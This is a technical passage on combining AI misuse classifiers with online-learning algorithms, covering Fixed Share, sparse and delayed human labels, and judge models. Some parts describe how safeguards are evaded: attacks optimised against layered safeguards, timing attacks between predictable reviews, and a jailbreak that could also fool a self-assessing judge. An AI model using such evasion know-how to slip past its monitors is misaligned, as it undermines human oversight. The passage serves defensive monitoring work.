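The comparison also excludes any joint rule that is not in the pool. In the example with 200 hard requests, the rule "block if A or C fires" catches all of them, but a combiner that chooses among single classifiers can satisfy its bound while missing about half.

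Such OR rules can be added to the pool without loosening the bound much, because the bound depends on K only through its logarithm. Suppose a provider has five classifiers and considers 20 thresholds for each, making 100 experts. There are ten pairs of classifiers and 400 ways to set the thresholds for each pair, so the pairwise OR rules add another 4,000 experts.

| Pool | Experts | Regret bound for 10,000 requests |
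|---|---|---|
| Five classifiers, one threshold each | 5 | 90 |
| Five classifiers, 20 thresholds each | 100 | 152 |
| The same, plus all pairwise OR rules | 4,100 | 204 |
| The same, plus OR rules joining three, four or five | 4,084,100 | 276 |

A larger pool is worth having if its best member improves on the smaller pool's best by more than the increase in the bound. Going from 5 experts to 4,100 adds 114 errors to the worst-case bound, so the best OR rule must make at least 114 fewer errors than the best single classifier. A smaller improvement is enough when error rates are low. If the best single classifier makes 100 errors and the best OR rule makes 50, the small-loss bound limits the combiner to about 120 errors with the small pool and about 87 with the large one.

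The regret bound of 204 is probably too pessimistic, because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same verdicts. Freund and Schapire's analysis covers groups of experts as well as single ones. If 40 of the 4,100 rules are almost equally good, their combined weight replaces the best expert's weight in the proof, and the same learning rate gives a regret of at most about 159 against the worst of the 40.

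The experts can also start with unequal weights. If the 100 single-classifier experts share half of the initial weight and the 4,000 pairs share the rest, the bound falls to 167 against a single classifier and rises only to 212 against a pair. That would suit a provider who expects one classifier to be enough most of the time.

Updating thousands of weights takes little computing. The combiner can work out all 4,100 verdicts from the same five scores, so the labelled requests need no extra model runs. Live traffic takes more computing. A single-classifier rule runs one model per request, while a pairwise rule also runs the second model whenever the first does not flag the request, which is almost always, because most requests are benign.

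OR rules also raise more false alarms. If two classifiers each block 0.5% of benign requests, joining them blocks between 0.5% and 1%. Over 10,000 benign requests, that adds up to 50 false alarms, or a loss of 5 if each has a loss of 0.1. The joint rule would then have to catch more than five additional harmful requests to be worth using. This is a reason to include pairs at stricter thresholds, since two strict classifiers joined may catch more harmful requests than one lenient classifier with the same number of false alarms.

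Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how quickly false alarms can add up. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 100 benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The worst single safeguard led to refusals on 39% of the prompts, and 60% were refused under at least one safeguard. That figure would have been 81% if the refusals had been independent, so the safeguards often led to refusals on the same prompts. Ordinary traffic would give much lower figures, because these prompts were chosen to be difficult and the unprotected model already refused 8% of them.

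Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the seven change what the model reads, which affects the others. A provider can calculate an OR rule's verdict from its classifiers' separate scores only if none of them changes the request or the answer.

The extra refusals did not always add protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards with prompts optimised against each pair, and no pair did better than its stronger member. In the closest case, 72.3% of attacks succeeded against the pair and 72.0% against the stronger safeguard alone. The pairs were made of weak safeguards, most of which hardly lowered the 74% success rate against the unprotected model. They left out the strongest safeguard, a separate classifier that cut the success rate to 3% by itself. Combining six of the weaker safeguards did lower the rate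 to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone.

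## What if the best classifier keeps changing?

The bounds for exponential weights compare the combiner with a single fixed classifier, so the combiner can stay within its bound while following a broken classifier for a long time.

Suppose classifier A has an average loss of 0.02 per request and B has 0.10, over 5,000 labelled requests. A's total loss is then 400 lower than B's. If a new attack raises A's loss to 0.50 per request while B's stays at 0.10, B gains 0.40 on A with each request and needs 1,000 more to catch up. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because exponential weights ranks classifiers by total loss, so A keeps the larger weight until its total exceeds B's.

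The combiner incurs about 400 in extra loss over those 1,000 rounds, but its regret barely reflects this. Over all 10,000 rounds, B is the best single classifier, with a total loss of 1,000. With η = 0.1, the combiner's total loss is about 1,007, so its regret is about 7. Following A for the first half and B for the second would have given a total loss of only 600.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a small addition to exponential weights. Their algorithm, Fixed Share, keeps one weight per expert and redistributes a little of the weight after every round, so no expert's weight gets close to zero. This is the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyse:

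1. Give each of the K experts a share of 1/K.
2. Make the decision using the current shares pᵢ(t), as before.
3. When the label arrives, apply the usual loss update: vᵢ = pᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)), divided by the total over all experts.
4. Take a fraction α from every expert and divide it equally: pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α)vᵢ + α/K.

Only the fourth step is new. The sharing rate α is small, roughly the fraction of rounds in which the provider expects the best classifier to change. With α = 0, the algorithm is exponential weights again. The original version divides each expert's shared weight among only the other K − 1 experts, which is the same rule with a slightly different α.

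With η = 0.1 and α = 0.0005 in the example, each loss update before the break multiplies B's weight relative to A's by exp(−0.008), and each share update gives B another 0.00025. The two effects balance when B's share is 3.0%. Under exponential weights, B's share would have fallen to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ by the break. After the break, B's weight relative to A's grows by about 4% a round. B's share is 9% after 25 rounds and 21% after 50, passes 50% in the 83rd, and is 67% after 100.

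The next table repeats the calculation for other sharing rates. The last column compares the combiner's total loss with 600, the loss it would have had by using A and then B.

| Sharing rate α | B's share before the break | Rounds until B has over half | Extra loss in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential weights) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1,000 | 407 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 123 | **61** |
| 0.0005 | 3.0% | 83 | 64 |
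| 0.001 | 5.9% | 66 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 17 | 364 |

Sharing adds some loss in every round because it always keeps some weight on the worse classifier. At α = 0.01, the combiner recovers in 17 rounds, but over the whole run it incurs almost as much extra loss as a combiner that doesn't share at all. The choice of α matters much less between 0.0001 and 0.001, so a rough guess is good enough here.

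### The tracking bound

Tracking regret compares the combiner with the best sequence of experts that changes at most m times. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, prove that a well-tuned Fixed Share keeps it below

√( (T/2) · [ (m+1) ln K + (T−1) H(m/(T−1)) ] )

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x) is the binary entropy, in natural logarithms.

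This is the bound √(T ln K / 2) with K, the number of experts, replaced by roughly the number of possible sequences of experts. A combiner could treat every sequence as an expert and run exponential weights on all of them. Choosing an expert for each of the m + 1 stretches adds (m+1) ln K to the logarithm, and choosing when the changes happen adds at most (T−1)H(m/(T−1)). The running case has about 8 × 10²⁰ sequences with exactly five changes. Fixed Share gives the same result as running exponential weights on the sequences with unequal starting weights, but it stores only four numbers.

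For four classifiers and 10,000 requests, the bound is 83 errors with no changes, 255 with one and 507 with five. The tuning for five changes is α = 0.0005 and a learning rate of η = 0.2, which is six times the rate for no changes. Most of the increase in the bound comes from not knowing when the changes will happen. With five changes, the timing term is 43 and the term for choosing classifiers is 8.

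The bound is much lower if the best sequence makes few errors. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the small-loss argument also applies to Fixed Share. If the best sequence with five changes makes 100 errors, replacing ln K in Freund and Schapire's bound with the bracketed quantity above gives a bound of 153 errors instead of 507.

If changes keep coming at a constant rate, the regret bound grows in proportion to T. Suppose the best classifier changed with each new threat Sangfor met, about once every 670 labelled requests. The bound would be 821 extra errors in 10,000 requests and about 8,200 in 100,000, which is an extra error rate of 8.2 percentage points however long the filter runs. With a single best classifier, that rate would shrink towards zero, but it doesn't here because the combiner has to learn again about every 670 requests.

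In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with the number of changes, m. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) gives a short argument that divides a run of T rounds into m + 1 equal blocks and makes the losses in each block random and independent of the others. The best fixed choice in each block will beat any algorithm by roughly the square root of the block's length, purely by luck, so the total regret is at least proportional to √(mT). This bound grows in proportion to T when m does. If the best classifier changes every round, the comparison sequence is right whenever any classifier is right, which no algorithm could match.

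The provider has to guess m to use the formulas for η and α, and the values they give can work poorly in practice. Devaine and colleagues combined 35 forecasts of Slovakian electricity demand and found that the theoretical learning rates were far from the best ones. They got better results by running many copies of the combiner with different settings and always using the copy with the lowest loss so far. This method has no guarantee, but a provider could easily use it because every copy can learn from the same labels and verdicts.

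### Gradual drift counts as one change

Suppose the ideal weighting moves slowly from all on A to all on B over 1,000 rounds. The tracking bound would be useless if it counted each of the 1,000 changes. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead measure the total weight moved, which is 1, the same as for a single abrupt switch, so the bound is 255 errors in both cases.

To see why, suppose we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, follow A until the ideal weighting gives B more than that number, and follow B from then on. This sequence switches once, and its expected loss equals that of the gradual weighting because, in each round, the probability of using each classifier equals its ideal weight. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use random sequences like this one in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* to prove more generally that dynamic regret, in which the comparison can move a little in every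 round, reduces to regret against occasional switches. An algorithm that handles abrupt changes can therefore also handle drift.

### Attacks that return

Fixed Share gives every classifier the same minimum weight, including those that have never performed well. If attacks come back, a classifier that was the best last spring should get more weight than those. Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth published an algorithm that does this in 2002, to answer a question from Yoav Freund. It is called mixing past posteriors, where a "posterior" is the set of weights just after a loss update.

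Only the fourth step differs. The combiner still takes a fraction α of every classifier's weight, but it redistributes that weight in proportion to each classifier's average posterior weight over all past rounds. A classifier that held nearly all the weight in 30% of past rounds receives about 30% of the redistributed weight.

Remembering past leaders makes little difference with four classifiers, because Fixed Share already gives each one 25% of the weight it redistributes. It matters much more in a large pool, such as the 4,100 thresholds and OR rules considered earlier. Suppose A and B in that pool have the losses from the opening example, every other rule does worse than both, and B is a specialist that led in 30% of past rounds. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.0005, B takes about 270 rounds to regain half the weight under Fixed Share and about 95 with memory.

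Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, made the method cheaper and improved its bound. The best version until then for an average over past posteriors gave more weight to recent ones, and computing it exactly meant storing every past set of shares. Robinson and Herbster keep only a running average s, which the combiner updates after each round as sᵢ ← (1 − θ)sᵢ + θvᵢ, with θ a small number. That takes two numbers per expert. Their bound, converted to losses between 0 and 1, gives these figures for 10,000 requests and 20 changes among three experts:

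| Experts in the pool | Fixed Share | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | **931** | 1,210 |
| 4,100 | 1,263 | **1,252** |
| 4,084,100 | 1,523 | **1,293** |

The memory bound includes an extra term each time an old expert returns, and in a small pool this term outweighs the benefit of memory. A provider with a handful of classifiers can therefore use plain Fixed Share even if attacks return. A provider that weighs thousands of rules has more reason to add memory, although at 4,100 rules the proven advantage is tiny and the argument for memory depends on recovery times like those above.

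Assos and colleagues attribute the unavoidable extra loss to three tasks: finding the small set of useful experts, choosing among them at each change, and locating the changes. For a finite list of experts, Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm comes close to this minimum for losses such as squared error. Assos and colleagues prove their own result for decisions that can vary continuously, such as the coefficients in a formula that combines classifier scores. Assuming that a well-known type of graph problem is hard, they show that no fast algorithm can get the full benefit of memory for such decisions, even if the best decision only alternates between two settings. A provider avoids this problem by choosing from a fixed list of rules.

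### A guarantee for every stretch of time

A tracking bound covers the whole run, so the combiner could still perform very badly for a week. A provider may want to know how the combiner will do over any 500 consecutive labelled requests.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) defines a measure for this case called strongly adaptive regret. At length τ, it is the combiner's worst regret over any τ consecutive rounds, compared with the best single expert in those rounds. An algorithm is strongly adaptive if, for every τ at once, this regret is close to the best achievable for a run of length τ. An older measure, adaptive regret, takes the worst case over intervals of all lengths together. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out that the worst-case value of adaptive regret over T rounds is at least of order √T, which makes it meaningless for short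 intervals. For example, √T is 100 in a run of 10,000 requests, and a limit of 100 errors is uninformative for an interval of 100 requests because the combiner can't make more errors than that anyway.

Daniely and colleagues' algorithm runs many copies of an ordinary combiner. It divides time into blocks several times over, using blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and starts a fresh copy at the beginning of every block. A second combiner weighs the copies by their recent performance. After the best classifier changes, the second combiner moves weight to copies that started after the change and so learned nothing from earlier rounds. Only one block of each length is active at a time, so 14 copies are running at round 10,000, each with four weights.

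The bound grows at the right rate, close to √τ, but its constants are very large. One term is 40 log(s+1)√τ, where s is the round in which the interval ends. For 500 requests ending at round 10,000, this term alone exceeds 8,000 errors, when at most 500 are possible. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in the running case, though the algorithm may still work well.

*Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2016) replaces the second combiner with one that has no learning rate. Each copy gets an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets in every round on whether the copy will do better than the combiner. The size of the bet sets the copy's weight. If the copy keeps doing better, its gambler gets richer and the bets grow, without anyone having to choose how fast. This improves the bound by a factor of √(log T). It also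 gives a tracking regret of order √(mT(ln K + ln T)), the same order as a well-tuned Fixed Share, without needing to know m. In two sets of experiments in the paper, one of them on expert advice, the method outperformed earlier ones.

Fixed Share can also give a guarantee for short intervals, with much better constants, if the provider chooses a maximum length in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound its regret over any interval of up to τ rounds by √((τ/2) ln(eKτ)). For four classifiers and τ = 500, with α = 0.002 and η = 0.37, the bound is 46 errors, compared with 19 for a combiner that started afresh at exactly the right moment. A provider that cares mainly about one time scale, such as a week of labels, would do better with this method than with 14 copies.

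*Dual Adaptivity* (2025) presents algorithms that adapt to both the type of loss and changes over time. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) proved that an algorithm with the best possible regret on every interval does not always have the best possible dynamic regret, contrary to a common belief. Their counterexamples use round decision spaces, such as a ball. The belief does hold for expert advice, where the decision is a set of shares, so a combiner that is close to optimal on every interval also handles gradual drift.

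Daniely and colleagues also proved that no combiner can guarantee strongly adaptive regret if it receives only the loss of the expert it followed, because it can't detect that another expert has become better without trying that expert.

### Classifiers that abstain, arrive or retire

We have assumed so far that every classifier gives a verdict on every request, but in practice one may time out, return an empty reply or cover only some languages. In the theory, an expert is "asleep" in a round when it gives no advice, and regret against each expert is measured only over the rounds when it was awake.

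Devaine and colleagues analyse a simple rule for this. The combiner decides using only the awake experts. After the label arrives, it applies the usual loss update to their weights, then rescales them so that their total is the same as before the update. Sleeping experts keep their weights.

If D returns nothing in the round worked by hand earlier, in which only A blocked a harmful request, the loss update still leaves A at 0.25 and lowers B and C to 0.152 each. Rescaling these three to their previous total of 0.75 gives A 0.339 and B and C 0.206 each, while D stays at 0.25. Without the rescaling, D's share of the total weight would rise just because it returned nothing.

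The regret against each classifier, counted only over its awake rounds, is still at most √(T ln K / 2), or 83 in the running case. This bound is too loose for a specialist that classifies only 200 of the 10,000 requests. Devaine and colleagues describe a variant with a separate learning rate for each expert, whose bound depends on the number of awake rounds instead of T. They found no difference in practice, so they used a simpler rule.

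This kind of regret can be misleading if classifiers abstain on hard requests. In the Slovakian data, the best single forecaster had a typical error of 30.4 megawatts on the days it made a forecast. The best sequence with up to ten changes had a higher error, 32.1 megawatts, because it had to cover every day, including days when some good forecasters abstained and all the others did badly. A provider comparing two classifiers should therefore use only the requests that both of them judged.

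The same scheme handles new and retired classifiers, since a classifier is asleep before its launch and after its removal. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) gives algorithms that don't require the number of new experts or their arrival times in advance. The bounds apply to losses such as the squared error of a score. If a single new classifier joins in round 5,000, the combiner's total squared error from then to round 10,000 exceeds that classifier's by at most about 22, and adding more classifiers later doesn't change this bound.

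Fixed Share can also add new classifiers. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) starts each new expert at a weight of zero and includes it in the next share update. With α = 0.0005 and five classifiers, that update gives the new classifier a weight of 0.0001, so it needs a clear advantage or a few hundred labels to gain influence. This is a reasonable precaution for a retrained classifier, but a provider replacing a classifier that has just failed may want to give the new one a larger initial weight.

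Adding retrained versions raises the regret bound only slightly. If Sangfor had kept all 15 of its updates alongside four original classifiers, ln K would have risen from 1.39 to 2.94, and the bound for five changes from 507 to about 551. Having to run every old version on each labelled request would probably be a bigger drawback.

| Pattern | Algorithm | Worst-case extra errors, 10,000 requests | Price |
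|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift from one classifier to another | Fixed Share, α = 0.0001, η = 0.1 | 255 | Slower recovery from abrupt breaks |
| A few abrupt breaks | Fixed Share, α = 0.0005, η = 0.2 | 507 for five breaks | Needs a rough guess at the number of breaks |
| Abrupt breaks at an unknown rate | Coin betting over blocks of doubling length | Of order √(mT(ln K + ln T)) | 14 copies of the combiner by round 10,000 |
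| Returning attacks, small pool | Fixed Share | 931 for 20 changes among three of four classifiers | No memory of which classifiers were useful |
| Returning attacks, thousands of rules or more | Mixing past posteriors | 1,252 for 20 changes among three of 4,100 rules | Two numbers per rule and a second rate to set |
| Classifiers that abstain, arrive or retire | Sleeping experts, with Fixed Share if the best one also changes | 83 against each classifier while awake, without changes | No guarantee for rounds when a classifier is asleep |

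## What if few requests are ever labelled?

The bounds so far assume that a correct label arrives after every request, but a provider can label only a small sample. A reviewer who spent one minute on each request would need about 167 hours to label 10,000 requests and 16,700 hours to label a million. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a human review queue that staff use to audit automated systems and decide edge cases. Some conversations never reach the provider's reviewers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic product checks for misuse among customers with zero-retention agreements while their conversations stay in their own cloud.

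A combiner can learn from a small sample of labelled requests if the provider picks the sample at random. The resulting guarantee is reasonable for common errors but nearly useless for rare attacks.

### Labelling at random

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, study a forecaster that sees the truth only when it asks, and can't ask often. The standard method flips a biased coin for each request and asks for a label with probability ε. Let Zₜ be 1 if the coin calls for a label and 0 otherwise. The combiner replaces each expert's loss with an estimate:

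ℓ̃ᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ(t) Zₜ / ε

With ε = 0.01, each labelled error counts as 100 errors, and unlabelled requests count as zero. This estimate of the loss is right on average, because ε × ℓᵢ(t)/ε = ℓᵢ(t). The combiner then uses these estimates to update the weights as usual.

The proof follows the earlier one, except that the estimates can be much larger than 1. For any x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2, so in one round

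ln W(t+1) − ln W(t) ≤ −η Σᵢ pᵢ(t) ℓ̃ᵢ(t) + (η²/2) Σᵢ pᵢ(t) ℓ̃ᵢ(t)²

The first sum averages h(t), the combiner's true loss. The second averages at most 1/ε, because each squared estimate is at most 1/ε² and is nonzero with probability at most ε. Adding up the rounds and comparing the total with the best expert's weight gives

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/(2ε)

The best learning rate is √(2ε ln K / T). With this rate, the bound is T√(2 ln K / n), where n = εT is the average number of labels.

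For a million requests, 10,000 labels and four classifiers, this is about 16,650 errors, or 1.7% of requests. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to the labelled rounds halves this figure to about 8,330. That is 100 times the 83 errors in the running case, because each labelled request now represents 100 requests.

| Labels per million requests | Review time at one minute each | Regret bound | Attacks in the sample, if 1 request in 10,000 is an attack |
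|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 52,660 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 167 hours | 16,650 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,670 hours | 5,270 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,700 hours | 1,665 | 100 |

No method does much better in the worst case. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, cite a lower bound of the same form, a constant times T√(ln(K−1)/n).

The bound improves if reviewers check a request before the filter decides. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case with content moderation in mind. The combiner gets every reviewed request right, while the best classifier gets some of them wrong, and this offsets part of the regret on other requests. With 10,000 reviews on average, the bound falls only from 16,650 to about 13,860. With 50,000, it falls from 7,450 to about 550. Few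 users would wait for a person to read their request, but a slower model could check it instead.

### Why the reviews must be unpredictable

The proof requires the coin to be independent of the request. If a provider reviews every hundredth request, an opponent who knows this can send every attack between reviews. The labelled sample then contains none of them, so a classifier that fails on all of these attacks keeps its weight. Collecting more labels on a similar schedule won't help.

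If the provider flips the coin after the request arrives, the opponent can't time attacks this way. At a review rate of 1%, someone who sends 300 attacks has a 5% chance that none are reviewed. A predictable schedule can cause trouble even without an opponent. If reviewers label only what arrives during office hours, the combiner learns which classifier works best on office-hours traffic.

A fixed budget creates a similar gap if labelling stops when the money runs out. At a 1% rate, the number of labels in a million requests has a standard deviation of about 100. Setting the rate at 0.97% makes the provider unlikely to exceed a budget of 10,000 labels.

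### One attack in 10,000 requests

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the million requests contain 100 attacks, and a random sample of 10,000 contains about one, with a 37% chance of containing none. Missing all 100 attacks adds at most 100 errors to a combiner's regret, far below a bound of 16,650.

The small-loss bound doesn't solve this. If the best classifier errs on 1% of requests, it makes about 100 errors in the sample, and scaling up the earlier bound of 18 gives about 1,800. This is much better than 16,650 but still 18 times the number of attacks.

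The combiner also can't tell good detectors from bad ones. If A catches 90% of attacks and B catches 50%, B misses 40 more attacks than A in the million requests, but only 0.4 more on average in the labelled sample. The provider would need about 25 labelled attacks, or 250,000 random labels, to find ten more misses by B than by A.

Most requests in a random sample have an obvious label. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe refuses 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. A 1% random sample would include about five of those refusals. Reviewing all 500 would take about eight hours.

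### Labelling disputed and high-scoring requests

A request on which all the classifiers agree changes neither the shares nor the regret, so labelling it does not improve the combiner.

Suppose the four classifiers disagree on 1% of the million requests. If the provider labels exactly those 10,000, the ordinary bound for 10,000 rounds applies, and the combiner makes at most 83 more errors than the best classifier over the whole million. If the provider instead labels 10,000 requests chosen at random, the bound is 8,330 more errors.

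To do this, the provider has to run every classifier on all its traffic. A large pool also has many more disputes, since rules with different thresholds often disagree. Castro and colleagues therefore measure disagreement by weight. If experts holding a share x of the weight vote to block, they request a label with probability

min(4x(1−x) + η/3, 1)

and divide the observed loss by that probability. An even split always gets a label. If the experts voting to block hold 10% of the weight, the probability is about 36%, and near-unanimous requests rarely get one.

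Labelling each request with probability 4x(1−x), where x is the weighted share of experts voting to flag it, keeps the same regret bound as labelling every request. The bound uses Hoeffding's lemma, which allows η²/8 for each round. For small η, a round adds only about η²x(1−x)/2, which is well below η²/8 when the vote is lopsided. Labelling at a rate q divides that amount by q, so q can fall to 4x(1−x) before the round exceeds η²/8.

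If 10% of requests draw dissent from at least one of the 4,100 rules in the earlier pool, but the dissenters usually hold about 1% of the weight, this scheme needs fewer than 7,000 labels per million requests once the weights have settled, with a regret bound of about 2,040. In the worst case, when the weight stays evenly divided, it needs labels for nearly every request.

Labelling disputed requests can't reveal an attack that every classifier misses. That matters little for reweighting, but the provider needs to find such attacks to retrain the classifiers. It can label requests with suspicious scores more often and label a random sample of the rest. Suppose 5,000 requests get a moderately high score from at least one classifier, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. The provider labels all of them and spends its other 5,000 labels at random on the remaining 995,000 requests. This gives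 it about 80 labelled attacks, compared with about one if it had used all 10,000 labels at random.

The drawback is more uncertainty about the other 20. Each one found now stands for 199 requests instead of 100, so the standard deviation of their estimated number rises from about 44 to 63. The estimate of the total number of attacks still improves, with its standard deviation falling from about 100 to 63.

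Large correction factors can also destabilise the weights. Suppose the provider samples by A's score alone, and a reviewer happens to label an attack that A scored low and B flagged. With η = 0.033, a correction factor of 199 would divide A's weight by more than 700 after a single label. The provider can prevent this by lowering the learning rate or setting a higher minimum sampling rate. Leaving out the correction would be worse, because the combiner would overcount errors on high-scoring requests. Those errors are mostly false alarms, so the combiner would favour classifiers that rarely flag requests.

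### When only one decision reveals the truth

Whether a request gets labelled can depend on whether the filter blocked it. If staff review only blocked requests, the provider never learns which harmful requests the filter let through. This is known as the "apple tasting" problem. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a version in which a sorter tastes each apple before discarding it but learns nothing about the apples that go to market.

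Blocking a request can also keep it from being labelled, because it leaves no answer for later monitoring to check. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) gives the similar example of a lender who finds out whether someone repays only after granting the loan.

A weighted vote can keep missing a new attack if only blocked requests are reviewed. Suppose classifier D, with 10% of the weight, is the only one that recognises the attack. The vote allows the attack every time, so no label arrives and D never gains weight for recognising it. A combiner that draws one classifier at random, in proportion to the weights, follows D 10% of the time, and each of those blocks produces a label.

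The combiner can work with these labels by measuring every loss relative to allowing the request. An expert that advises "allow" always has a relative loss of 0, and one that advises "block" has +1 if the request was benign and −1 if it was harmful. This subtracts the same amount from every expert's loss, so the regret is unchanged. The combiner now needs a label only when it blocks, and it divides the relative loss by the probability of blocking, as before.

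Bechavod and colleagues prove that this general conversion at most doubles the regret bound of a bandit algorithm, which uses only the loss of the decision it made. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the best achievable worst-case regret over T requests grows in proportion to √T, the same rate as with full labels. A cruder method blocks about T^(2/3) requests in a row to collect labels and then stops exploring. For a million requests, that would mean blocking 10,000.

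Even the better method has to block some benign requests just to learn from them. A provider that can label allowed requests offline should label a random sample of them instead.

### Labels that arrive late

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, handle delay by running several copies of the combiner. Each request goes to a copy that is not waiting for a label, and if every copy is waiting, the system starts a new one. Each copy learns as if labels were immediate, but only from its own share of the requests. If at most G labels are outstanding at once, there are at most G + 1 copies, and for exponential weights the regret is at most

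√((G+1) T ln K / 2)

If the running case's 10,000 labels are spread over two months, a one-day delay leaves about 164 outstanding, and the bound rises from 83 to about 1,070. With a constant delay, an opponent can make the regret this large by keeping the losses the same for 165 rounds and then changing them, so that every label arrives after the conditions it describes have ended. Joulani and colleagues show that if the requests come from a stable source, the delay adds an amount proportional to G to the regret instead of multiplying it.

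The proof assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the combiner's decision. This assumption may fail in a live filter, where users can appeal a block immediately but nobody complains about a miss.

Newer bounds depend on the total delay, summed over all labels, so they are better when reviewers are usually prompt. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives bounds that grow with the square root of this total. Suppose reviewers fall behind once, leaving 1,000 labels outstanding with an average wait of 500 rounds. The total delay is 500,000, and its square root is about 700, compared with a bound of about 2,630 for separate copies. The comparison is rough because the newer bounds leave out constant factors. For losses with enough curvature, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) proves that regret can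 grow only logarithmically with T if few labels are outstanding at any time.

### Cheap labels from a judging model

A judging model can label far more traffic than people can. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system gives the same model a short hidden instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the system adds less than 2% to computing costs, while a separate safety model can take up nearly a quarter of a system's compute.

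Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger, prompted classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of what that classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority cases. Because the reference standard is a model's verdict rather than a person's, the 78% doesn't account for harms that both models overlook. Still, the researchers report that the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

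The 1% false positive rate matters a lot when attacks are rare. In a million conversations with 100 attacks, these rates would produce about 78 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be attacks. A combiner that treated every flag as a correct label would penalize its classifiers for missing thousands of attacks that never happened. The flags are much more useful for choosing which conversations people should review. Reviewing all of them would take about 10,000 human labels and find about 78 attacks, while a random sample of the same size would contain about one.

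Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, points out that a language model's verdicts are often plain yes-or-no labels and that the model has no information about how rare the positive class is. Pospisil recommends converting the verdict into a probability with a simple statistical model, such as a logistic regression. Here, a flagged conversation would have a 0.8% chance of being an attack. The combiner could then assign a classifier a loss of 0.008, instead of 1, for allowing that conversation.

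Labelling errors that are unrelated to the classifiers' errors only slow learning. If a judge gives the wrong label to a random 10% of requests, the expected difference between two classifiers' losses shrinks to 80% of its true size. The bound of 83 rises to 104, and the best classifier still has the lowest expected loss.

Blind spots that the judge shares with a classifier are worse. Suppose the labelled requests include 100 attacks of a new kind that B catches and A misses. With correct labels and η = 0.1, A's weight falls by a factor of about 22,000 relative to B's. If the judge also misses these attacks, it records no errors for A and 100 false alarms for B. At a loss of 0.1 per false alarm, B's weight relative to A's falls to 37% of its earlier value. The regret bound still holds, but only for losses computed from the judge's labels, and collecting more of these labels moves the weights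 further in the wrong direction. Training a classifier on its own labels carries a similar risk.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, warns that a jailbreak that gets the model to answer might also get it to judge the conversation harmless, whereas a small separate classifier is isolated from whatever influenced the main model. O'Shei offers no measurements, but the argument is a good reason not to use self-assessment as the only judge of a classifier that reads the same model's activations.

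A random sample of human labels can correct the judge. In Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, the combiner starts with a guess m at each expert's loss and corrects it whenever a label arrives:

ℓ̃ = m + (ℓ − m) Z / ε

They base the guess on past losses, but a provider could instead base it on the loss that the judge's verdict implies. If the human labels are correct and the coin is random, the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is.

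A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than using no judge. Without a judge, the guess for a classifier's error on each request is zero, which is correct whenever the classifier is right. A judge that is wrong on 1% of requests adds noise when grading a classifier that is wrong on only 0.5%. But on disputed requests, where about half the verdicts are wrong if the classifiers split evenly, a judge that errs 10% of the time would cut the variance to about a fifth of what it would be without one.

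Even with this correction, the provider will be slow to find a blind spot that A and the judge share if the attacks are rare, because a 1% human sample would include about one of the 100 attacks that both miss. The provider can find these attacks sooner by having people read the requests that B flags and the judge clears. If B flags 0.5% of a million requests, people would read at most 5,000.

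## Can false alarms be held under a fixed limit?

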